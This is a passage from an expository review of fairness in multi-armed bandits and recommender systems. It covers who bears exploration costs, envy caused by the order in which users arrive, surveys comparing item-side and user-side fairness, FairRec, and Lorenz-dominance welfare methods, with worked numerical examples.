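In a 2021 simulation with the drug values above, total regret after 3,000 rounds was 4.7 percent higher than under the standard algorithm. Baek and Farias also measured how much of the total saving from shared data the Nash solution gives up. On randomly generated problems, the median was 7 percent with three groups and under 2 percent with 50. It was 33 to 52 percent when one group had access to every arm and each of the others had access to only two. In a test using records of about 5,700 patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose varies up to tenfold, dividing exploration fairly between groups defined by race or age evened out the savings and slightly increased total regret.

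Nash welfare is easier to defend here than when it multiplies click rates, because zero here represents what each group would get without the others. But this baseline preserves the groups' unequal starting points. The older patients have the worse standard drug and still bear twice as much regret. Equal regret would also leave both groups better off than learning alone, for a total of about 64. Someone who thinks fairness should make up for a disadvantage would probably prefer equal regret.

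Groups' interests don't always conflict. If the new drug had been the best option for older patients, they would have kept taking it for their own benefit, and younger patients would have learned about it without anyone giving up a better treatment.

### Users who may refuse

So far, the algorithm has decided who tests which option, but users of a recommender system can ignore its advice. Each user would rather benefit from other people's tests than do the testing. Slivkins shows how this can leave a good option untested forever. Suppose people expect restaurant A to be worth 0.6 and restaurant B to be worth 0.5. The first customer goes to A and reports that it is worth 0.55. Since this is still above 0.5, everyone else goes to A as well, and nobody finds out that B is worth 0.9.

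The platform can overcome this by hiding which recommendations are tests, as the second version of Bahar and colleagues' algorithm does. But hiding the tests doesn't spread them evenly among users, and the users who receive them may never find out.

Users who make several choices in a row have some reason to explore for themselves. Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026), in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, proved that this incentive usually isn't enough. In their model, each user sees all earlier results and makes a fixed number of choices, incurring a small penalty for each. There is still a lasting chance that everyone gives up on the better option, so expected regret grows in proportion to the number of users. This holds whether users care about their total reward, their best result or their worst.

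*Bayesian Exploration with Heterogeneous Agents* (Immorlica, Mao and colleagues, 2019) shows that when users have different tastes, a platform may never be able to persuade some types of user to try some options. If the platform knows each user's type, a wider variety of types can only increase what it can test. If types are private, variety can reduce what it can test, because the platform can't interpret a result without knowing the user's type. Users who can't be persuaded depend on other people's tests, so willingness to follow advice also determines who bears the cost of exploration.

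### The advantage of arriving second

*Envious Explore and Exploit* examines a different source of inequality, the order in which users arrive. In its model, N users with identical tastes each visit once per round, in some order. An arm's reward can change between rounds but not within one. For example, a restaurant's daily special is equally good for everyone who orders it that day, and a road's travel time is the same for everyone during one rush hour. In an ordinary bandit problem, the need to explore declines as the algorithm learns. Here, results from earlier rounds don't reveal the current rewards, so someone has to explore in every round.

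Suppose there are two users and two arms, and each arm's reward is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The system gives arm 1 to the first user who arrives. If the reward is at least 0.5, the second user also gets arm 1. Otherwise, the second user gets arm 2.

The first user can expect a reward of 1/2. Half of the time, the first user's arm turns out to be worth 0.5 or more, and the second user gets the same arm, with an average reward of 3/4. The other half of the time, the second user gets an untested arm with an average reward of 1/2. The second user can therefore expect 5/8, which is 1/8 more than the first.

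| Round | First to arrive | Arm 1 | Arm 2 | User 1 gets | User 2 gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User 2 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | User 1 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| 3 | User 2 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| Total | | | | 1.88 | 0.85 |

User 2 ends up 1.03 behind. It lost 0.65 of this in round 3 because it arrived early, and the other 0.38 in round 2, when it arrived later but the untested arm was worse. Later users do better on average, but not in every round.

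Envy in this model is the largest difference between any two users' total rewards. This fits the usual definition because the users have identical tastes, so User 2 would have gotten 1.88 from User 1's recommendations.

### How fast the gap grows

Suppose first that the order of arrival is random in every round. The difference between two users' rewards in a round is then as likely to favor one as the other, so the gap between their totals behaves like a random walk. Such a walk typically moves a distance proportional to the square root of the number of steps. If V is the variance of that difference, added up over all T rounds, the largest envy at any point is on average at most

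2 × √(V × ln N)

and at least a constant times √V. The ln N comes from taking the largest gap among all pairs of users. The lower bound relates how far a random walk strays to the sizes of its steps. It requires V to be at least √T, which excludes systems that give everyone the same arm and so create no envy.

The proof of the upper bound wrongly assumes that a difference with a small variance is almost never large, which is false for a difference that is usually 0 but occasionally 1. Standard inequalities for such cases give a bound with the same rate of growth, but with a larger constant and an extra term of order ln N.

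Envy can decrease as the number of users grows. If the system tries new arms at the start of each round and then settles on one, at most K users explore, where K is the number of arms, and everyone else gets the same reward. With 100 users and three arms, at least 96 percent of pairs of users receive equal rewards in a given round. Envy then grows at most as √(T × K × ln N / N), where T is the number of rounds and N is the number of users.

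The system may also be able to influence the order in which users arrive, for example by notifying some earlier than others. It tries to get the users with the highest totals so far to arrive first. The parameter δ measures its influence. For any two users, the one with the higher total arrives earlier with probability at least (1 + δ)/2. This tends to shrink the gap between their totals, provided that later users do better on average.

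The proof ranks users by their totals and bounds the gaps between neighbors in the ranking. The pull makes very large gaps exponentially unlikely, so each gap has a constant average size, however many rounds there are. Adding up the N − 1 gaps gives a bound on envy proportional to N/δ. In the worst case, one user always arrives first and another always arrives last, so the advantage builds up in every round.

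| Order of arrival | How envy grows | Average envy after 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Random | √T | 23 |
| Nudged, with δ at 0.5 | Stays constant | 0.67 |
| Same user always first | T | 1,250 |

The two users' combined reward averages 11,250 in all three cases, because the order changes only how the reward is split between them. The general bound for nudging guarantees only that envy in the second row stays below about 70, which is roughly a hundred times the actual figure.

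Envy also grows as √T, but for a different reason, in work by Benade and colleagues (2018) on dividing goods that arrive one at a time, such as donations to a food bank. *Envious Explore and Exploit* explains that each item in that setting can go to only one person, and envy arises because people value the items differently. If everyone valued the items the same way, giving each one to whoever had received the least so far would keep envy to at most 1. In the arrival model, several users can share the same arm, and envy arises because nobody knows its value until someone has tried it.

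### Capping the gap

If the system can't influence the order, it can limit envy by changing its recommendations. For two users and two arms with random arrival, the paper gives an algorithm that keeps envy at or below a chosen limit C. The algorithm needs to know who each user is and how the rewards are distributed.

1. Give the first user arm 1.
2. If the reward is above 0.5, give the second user arm 1 as well.
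3. Otherwise, check whether any possible reward from arm 2 would push the gap between the users' totals above C.
4. If so, give the second user arm 1 again. If not, give them arm 2.

Suppose C is 1, and the first user to arrive is already ahead by 0.3 and gets 0.4 from arm 1. If the second user gets arm 2, the first user's lead will end up between −0.3 and 0.7, so the algorithm can use arm 2. If the lead had started at 0.7, a poor reward from arm 2 could have raised it to 1.1, which is more than C, so the users would both have received 0.4 from arm 1.

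When C = 1, the combined reward averages at least 1 + 1/16 per round. The best possible average is 1 + 1/8, and giving both users the same arm every time yields 1, so the capped algorithm keeps at least half of the benefit of exploring. To prove this, the paper shows that the current gap is no more likely to exceed any given value than a number drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, so when arm 1 gives a low reward, the check in step 3 allows arm 2 at least half the time.

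For larger limits, the paper conjectures an average of at least 1 + 1/8 − 1/(16C). If the conjecture holds, the loss with a limit of 10 would be at most 1/160 per round.

The strict cap is hard to justify, however. When it takes effect, the second user gets an arm that has just given a poor result, and the first user gains nothing. After 10,000 rounds without a cap, the two users average 5,625 each, with a typical gap of 23, so the user behind has about 5,613. With the cap at 1, the average in simulations is about 5,313 each. Even a very unlucky user who fell 90 behind without the cap would have about 5,580. The cap makes the users more equal by making both worse off. Nudging avoids this because it doesn't change the total.

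### What the simulations tested

The paper's 2025 simulations mostly had two users and 10,000 rounds, with results averaged over 1,000 runs. One version had four arms with rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the system explored until it found one above 0.75. The other had three arms with success rates of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, which the system tried in that order until one succeeded.

Envy closely followed the predicted curves in both versions. It grew in proportion to T in the worst case and to √T under random arrival, and stayed nearly flat with nudging. It also fell roughly in proportion to 1/δ as the system's influence increased. When the number of users rose from 2 to 20, envy under random arrival at first increased and then declined. With nudging, it increased more slowly than the number of users, which suggests that the proven bound could be tightened.

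The capped algorithm's average rewards matched the proven minimum when C was 1 and were at or above the conjectured minimum for limits up to 40.

The simulated users arrived and received rewards exactly as the model assumes, so the simulations confirm the mathematics but provide no evidence about how much of the inequality on real services comes from the order of arrival.

### Does the order of arrival matter in practice?

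Under random arrival, envy matters less over time. In the two-user example, the average gap is about 4 percent of a user's total after 100 rounds but only 0.4 percent after 10,000. All users also have the same prospects at the start of each round. A user who ends up slightly behind has had bad luck, and it isn't clear that the system has wronged them.

This objection is much weaker when habit determines the order in which people arrive, as it often does. A commuter who leaves at six every morning tests the roads for one who leaves at eight. With the example's figures, the early commuter would be about 31 behind after 250 working days, compared with a typical gap of less than 4 if they had left in random order. The gap would grow by 1/8 per day for as long as both kept to their schedules. The theory's worst case may therefore be more realistic than it sounds.

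Nudging also depends on users' cooperation. The model assumes that they don't act strategically, but the system nudges the people who have gained the most to give up the advantage of arriving late. Anyone who noticed this would have a reason to ignore the notification and let others go first, as Jung and colleagues' free riders do. If everyone waited, there would be no results to learn from.

The assumption of one visit per round is also unrealistic. Some people open a navigation app several times a day and others once a week. A frequent user might test a road in the morning and use the result in the afternoon, so the person who bears the burden of exploration would also benefit from it. Someone who used the app only at quiet times might do more than their share of testing. The paper leaves these cases open, along with rewards that change gradually during a round.

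This definition of envy depends on the assumption that diners have identical tastes. If tastes differed, a diner could have a lower total than another but would gain nothing from receiving the other's recommendations, so the difference in totals would no longer measure envy. Different tastes may also reduce the advantage of arriving late, because an early diner's reaction reveals less about what a later diner would enjoy.

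## Fairness to items and fairness to users compared

In 2025, *Envious Explore and Exploit* claimed that research on fair bandit algorithms had mostly focused on fairness to arms and left fairness to users "relatively underexplored". *Achieving User-Side Fairness in Contextual Bandits* (Huang, Labille and colleagues, 2020) had already made the same complaint. Surveys of the literature provide a check on this claim, and the result for bandits differs from the result for recommender systems in general.

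### Counting the papers

The claim is well supported for bandit theory. In *Survey on Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Gajane, Saxena and colleagues list the theoretical results they consider noteworthy for a single learning algorithm. Of the 15 results on bandits, 13 concern fairness to arms. The list probably overstates the imbalance, because it is selective and leaves out problems with several users, where Nash welfare is a common goal.

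Some of those arms are people. Joseph and colleagues had job and loan applicants in mind, and Chen and colleagues use "users" for the people their algorithm assigns tasks to, although each of them is an arm. Celis and colleagues' method counts as protecting arms because it limits how often groups of articles appear, but they designed it to keep readers from seeing only one side.

Recommender research as a whole is more evenly split between items and users. *A Survey on the Fairness of Recommender Systems* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2022) classifies 74 papers from leading conferences and journals, published from 2017 to 2022. Forty deal only with items, 23 only with users, seven with each side separately, and four with both jointly. By 2023, there was enough work on users for a separate systematic survey, *Consumer-side Fairness in Recommender Systems*.

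Research on recommenders that use large language models instead addresses fairness to users more often than fairness to items. The main table in Ma, Chen and colleagues' *Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems* (2026) has 23 entries on users, 15 on items and 10 on both, with a few papers appearing twice.

| Survey | What it covers | Arms or items only | Users only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
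| Gajane and colleagues | 15 bandit results, to 2022 | 87% | 13% | 0% |
| Wang and colleagues | 74 recommender papers, 2017 to 2022 | 54% | 31% | 15% |
| Ma and colleagues | 48 entries on language-model recommenders, to 2026 | 31% | 48% | 21% |

Few papers consider fairness to both sides, items and users. *A Survey of Research on Fair Recommender Systems* (Deldjoo, Jannach and colleagues, 2022) covers 157 papers, the large majority of which consider only one side. Deldjoo and colleagues found these papers by searching titles in DBLP, a computer science bibliography, for terms such as "fair recommend" and "bias ranking", then following references and adding papers they already knew. *CPFair* (2022) reports that 9.1 percent of fairness papers from the previous two years dealt with more than one side, and only 3.6 percent proposed an algorithm for two.

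In recommender research, "fairness to users" usually has a narrower meaning than in the last few sections. According to the survey by Wang and colleagues, the most common version requires similar results for different groups, such as equally accurate recommendations for men and women. Only four of the 74 papers in the survey use envy-freeness. The complaint in *Envious Explore and Exploit* was specifically about envy, and on that point it seems right.

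### Bandit algorithms on the users' side

Huang and colleagues' algorithm is one of the two exceptions in Gajane and colleagues' list. Huang and colleagues give the example of two ninth-graders, Alice and Bob, who have the same grades, but the educational videos recommended to them are worth 0.60 to Alice and 0.80 to Bob. Giving equal exposure to videos with male and female speakers wouldn't necessarily help Alice. Huang and colleagues instead require the two groups of students to have equal average rewards, within a tolerance τ.

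The Fair-LinUCB algorithm tracks each group's average reward, both overall and from each arm. It adjusts LinUCB's score for an arm according to how much that arm contributes to the gap between the groups. Its proven regret bound exceeds LinUCB's by only an additive constant and still grows roughly as √T.

That guarantee is limited. Huang and colleagues define regret against each user's best item, so if regret grows only as √T, almost everyone must end up with something close to their best item. In the earlier example of a divided audience, the best items please one half 100 percent of the time and the other half 80 percent. An algorithm with such low regret can't close this gap, but it can correct differences caused by poor recommendations, which is arguably all it should do.

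*Stochastic Bandits for Egalitarian Assignment* (2024) aims to maximize the total reward of the worst-off user when users can't share arms. Its algorithm picks the arms with the highest upper confidence bounds, as many as there are users, and rotates the users among them over a block of rounds. If item A gives an average reward of 0.8 and item B gives 0.6, two users who take turns would each average 0.7, while two users who each kept one item would average 0.8 and 0.6. In reinforcement learning more broadly, where actions can also change the future situation, *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (Reuel and Ma, 2024) describes several definitions of fairness based on users' welfare, as well as definitions that protect the options.

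### Why arms came first

Work on fairness in bandits probably focuses on arms largely because the standard objective, minimizing regret, already counts what users lose but leaves out the arms' interests. Deldjoo and colleagues similarly note that computer scientists working on recommenders traditionally concentrated on value to consumers. Researchers who start from that focus may well think that users are already taken care of.

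Arms are also easier to study than users. A platform knows exactly how often it has shown B, but it doesn't know how much a user would have enjoyed the songs it never played. An audit for envy therefore needs inside access, as Do and colleagues acknowledge. It is also easier to say what an item deserves than what a user deserves. Wang and colleagues' survey found little work on giving users results in proportion to merit, probably because people readily associate items with quality.

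The available data also make fairness to items easier to study. More than a third of the papers that Deldjoo and colleagues reviewed use MovieLens, even though some versions contain no sensitive information about users. But any set of ratings shows which films are popular, and many researchers take fairness to items to mean more exposure for unpopular ones. Deldjoo and colleagues are skeptical of this, since a film may be unpopular because it is bad. Some research on fairness to items therefore has little to do with harm to the people who make them.

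Language models provide a rough test of the measurement explanation. A researcher can easily change the gender or nationality in a prompt and compare the resulting recommendations, but equivalent information about providers is rarely available. In Ma and colleagues' table, 13 of the 23 user entries concern social attributes of this kind, and the corresponding cell for items is empty. Ma and colleagues interpret the gaps in their table as limits on measurement, not as evidence of which problems matter most.

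### When fairness to items creates envy

Only some rules that protect items make users envy each other. Do and colleagues compare two rules from Singh and Joachims's work on rankings, both of which apply to each user separately.

- **Parity of exposure:** each category's share of the recommendations equals its share of the catalog. If half the songs are by women, half of every user's recommendations are by women.
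- **Equity of exposure:** each category's share of the recommendations equals its share of the total relevance to that user.

Parity creates no envy, provided that each user gets the best recommendations the rule allows. The proof takes one step. Everyone faces the same constraint, so user n's policy was also available to user m. Since the system chose m's policy as the best available for m,

u_m(π_m) ≥ u_m(π_n)

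Under equity, the constraint depends on the user's tastes, so the system may be able to give one user a list that it can't give another. Suppose there are two items, a and b, each in its own category. Two users both value a at 1, but the first values b at 0.6 and the second values it at 0. Equity requires the first user to get a in 1/1.6 of cases, or 62.5 percent, and b in the other 37.5 percent, for a utility of 0.625 + 0.375 × 0.6 = 0.85. The second user always gets a, which would give the first user a utility of 1.

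The first user is worse off for liking more things. If she stopped clicking on b, the system would eventually estimate that she didn't like it and show her only a.

Do and colleagues note that applying the rule on average across the whole audience doesn't remove the problem unless the system also enforces envy-freeness. The following table shows the results for the same two users when the system maximizes total utility under each rule.

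| Rule | First user | Second user | First user's envy | Share of showings for b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0% |
| Equity for each user | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 19% |
| Equity across the audience | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 23% |
| Equity across the audience, without envy | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0 | 23% |
| Parity | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0 | 50% |

Averaging across the audience increases envy because the system gives all of b's showings to the only user who likes it. Only the allocation in the fourth row gives b 23 percent of the showings without envy. Both users would rather see less of b, so whichever user saw it more often would envy the other. Showing it to both equally often avoids this, but the second user is then shown an item that is worthless to her.

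Parity also passes the test, but both users do worse than under equity for each user, so the theorem is a weak argument for parity. It is more useful as a warning that a platform can't assume a rule for items will also prevent envy between users.

### Does one side have to lose?

Wang and colleagues' survey goes further and states that when fairness to items improves, fairness to users must get worse or stay the same. This can't be true in general. If the site with the divided audience learns which users prefer B and shows them B instead of A, B gains exposure, those users are better served, and the others lose nothing. The users' rewards also become more equal.

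The Netflix experiment of early 2025 had similar results for moderately popular titles, but better predictions helped the least popular ones very little. Once a system has made all the improvements that leave nobody worse off, giving weak items more exposure makes users worse off.

Users may also regain, over time, some of what they give up for fairness to items. Reuel and Ma describe how creators who get too little exposure could leave a platform, making its content more uniform and its users less satisfied. This argument is plausible for a service that relies on thousands of small creators, but it justifies only enough exposure to keep them.

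Exposure can also bring items very little benefit. Wang and colleagues warn in their survey that a platform could meet an exposure target by recommending disadvantaged items to inactive users. The items would be shown more often, but their click rates would fall, and their providers might still lose confidence in the platform.

### FairRec: copies and turns

FairRec, which Patro, Biswas and colleagues proposed in 2020, guarantees something to both items and users. Deldjoo and colleagues describe it as a problem of dividing goods that can't be split, in this case places on users' lists. With m users, k places on each list and n items, an equal division would give each item m × k / n places. This is the item's maximin share, the most that the worst-off item could get. The designer promises each item a fraction α of this share.

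1. Make α × m × k / n copies of each item, rounded down.
2. Let users take turns in a fixed order. At each turn, the user gets the remaining item that is most relevant to them and not yet on their list.
3. When the copies run out, fill the remaining places with whatever is most relevant to each user.

Most items are certain to get their promised places. Users are guaranteed envy-freeness up to one item, which means that if one user envies another's list, removing one item from that list would end the envy.

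Suppose three users with identical tastes each get a list of two of the items A, B and C, and the value of a list is the sum of its items' success rates.

| α | First user | Second user | Third user | Total | Places for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A, B (1.4) | A, B (1.4) | A, B (1.4) | 4.2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | A, B (1.4) | A, B (1.4) | A, C (1.0) | 3.8 | 1 |
| 1 | A, B (1.4) | A, C (1.0) | B, C (0.8) | 3.2 | 2 |

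With the full guarantee, users lose 24 percent of the total value, and the third user loses 43 percent. The third user's list still passes, because without A the first user's list would be worth only 0.6. Disregarding one item is a large concession in a list of two, but matters much less in a list of twenty.

This example is deliberately harsh because everyone wants the same two items. When tastes differ, many copies go to people who would have chosen those items anyway. Patro and colleagues tested FairRec on real-world data and reported only a marginal loss in overall recommendation quality.

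A more basic problem is that the guarantee to users relies on estimated relevance scores. Do and colleagues point out that FairRec can't guarantee fairness to users unless someone also verifies that those scores match what users like. If the system wrongly predicts that a choral singer likes pop, her list may be envy-free according to the scores even though she would much prefer someone else's.

### Lorenz dominance: helping the worst-off first

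A second approach replaces fixed guarantees with a preference for helping whoever has the least utility. It starts from Lorenz curves, which economists use to compare unequal distributions. A Lorenz curve plots the running total of everyone's utility, sorted from lowest to highest. One outcome dominates another if its curve is never lower and is higher at some point.

Suppose two items could receive either 90 and 10 showings or 50 each. Starting with the smaller number, the running totals are 10 and 100 for the first split and 50 and 100 for the second, so the equal split dominates. If the unequal split were 80 and 30 instead, its running totals would be 30 and 110, and neither split would dominate. The criterion rules out wasteful inequality but leaves open how much total utility to give up for equality.

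The designer settles that question by choosing a welfare function. In *Fair allocation of exposure in recommender systems*, Do and Usunier (2023) add a concave function of each producer's exposure to the usual measure of quality for users. "Concave" means that each extra view counts for less than the one before, so a view counts for more when it goes to a producer with 10 views than to one with 10 million. They prove that the resulting rankings are efficient and give priority to the worst-off.

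For the example site, one such objective is

users' average reward + β × [ln(A's share) + ln(B's share) + ln(C's share)]

where β is the weight on items. The best shares are as follows.

| β | A | B | C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.80 |
| 0.02 | 87.8% | 9.0% | 3.2% | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 59.7% | 27.2% | 13.0% | 0.67 |
| 1 | 36.3% | 33.9% | 29.8% | 0.55 |

When β is 0.1, C's exposure and users' reward are both slightly higher than under the proportional rule, where they are 12.5 percent and 0.65. Both gains come from reducing B's exposure from 37.5 percent to 27.2 percent.

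The right weight depends on the size of the catalog. If the site adds 99 more items as weak as C and leaves β at 0.02, the weak items together get 97 percent of the showings, and the average reward falls to 0.21. Dividing β by the number of items avoids this, but then each weak item gets a very small share of the showings.

Do and Usunier also use Gini welfare functions, which sort producers by exposure and give the most weight to those with the least. Reuel and Ma write the general form as

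w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_Dv_D

where v₁ is the lowest utility, v₂ the next lowest and so on, and the w's are the weights. If w₁ is 1 and the rest are 0, only the worst-off counts. Equal weights give the ordinary sum. The designer can choose anything in between, and can apply a similar function to users, so that the method also gives priority to people whose recommendations are poor.

### Bandits with concave rewards

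The Lorenz method assumes that user preferences are already known. In 2023, Do, Dohmatob and colleagues extended it to bandits in work on contextual bandits with concave rewards. This is difficult because the objective depends on the whole history of exposure, so no single round has a reward that an ordinary bandit algorithm could maximize.

Their solution is to calculate, in each round, how much showing each item once more would raise the objective. For the example site, the procedure works as follows.

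1. Estimate how much the current user would like each item, with an allowance for uncertainty.
2. Add a bonus of β divided by the item's share of the showings so far.
3. Show the item with the highest total, record the result, and return to step 1.

Suppose β is 0.1, the estimates are accurate, and A, B and C have had 70, 20 and 10 percent of the showings. Their bonuses are 0.14, 0.5 and 1, so their scores are 0.94, 1.1 and 1.2. C has the highest score, so the next user sees C. As C's share grows, its bonus shrinks. The three scores are equal, at about 0.97, when the shares reach 59.7, 27.2 and 13.0 percent, which are the best shares in the table above.

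The bonus resembles the debt in Li, Liu and Ji's algorithm for minimum shares, but it doesn't guarantee an item any particular share. An item's exposure depends on how much users give up for it. Because step 1 uses the current user's tastes, C goes mainly to people who are likely to enjoy it.

Do, Dohmatob and colleagues proved that the loss per round relative to the best policy for the chosen objective shrinks to zero. They did so by converting the problem into an ordinary bandit problem in which the reward is the item's contribution to the objective. To produce a ranked list, the system only has to sort items by their adjusted scores, so the method takes about as much computation as an ordinary ranking.

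### What the combined methods cost

In simulations with music data, Do and Usunier reduced inequality of exposure among producers with little loss in the quality of users' recommendations. A method that imposed hard limits on each producer's exposure reduced quality severely. This is expected because a hard limit applies no matter how much users lose, whereas a welfare function allows an item less exposure when the loss to users is too large for the chosen weight.

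The flexibility has a downside for producers. An artist can hold a platform to a promise of 10 percent of an equal share of exposure, but if the platform only places a low weight on inequality, she has no specific amount to demand. FairRec's guarantee is therefore easier to enforce, although it reduces recommendation quality more.

*CPFair* reports an even better result, improving fairness to both users and items while raising overall accuracy. It reorders existing lists, and Deldjoo and colleagues explain that it groups users by how active they are and items by popularity. They question whether it is unfair for active users to get better recommendations, since the system has more information about them. An improvement on this measure of user fairness may therefore be weak evidence about whether anyone was treated unjustly.

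None of these tests measured how users or producers would respond over months. Do and Usunier acknowledge that most work on fairness assumes fixed behavior, although real recommendations change people's habits and preferences. If hearing C more often led listeners to like it, they would give up less enjoyment over time. But C would lose its audience if they switched to a service that played only A.
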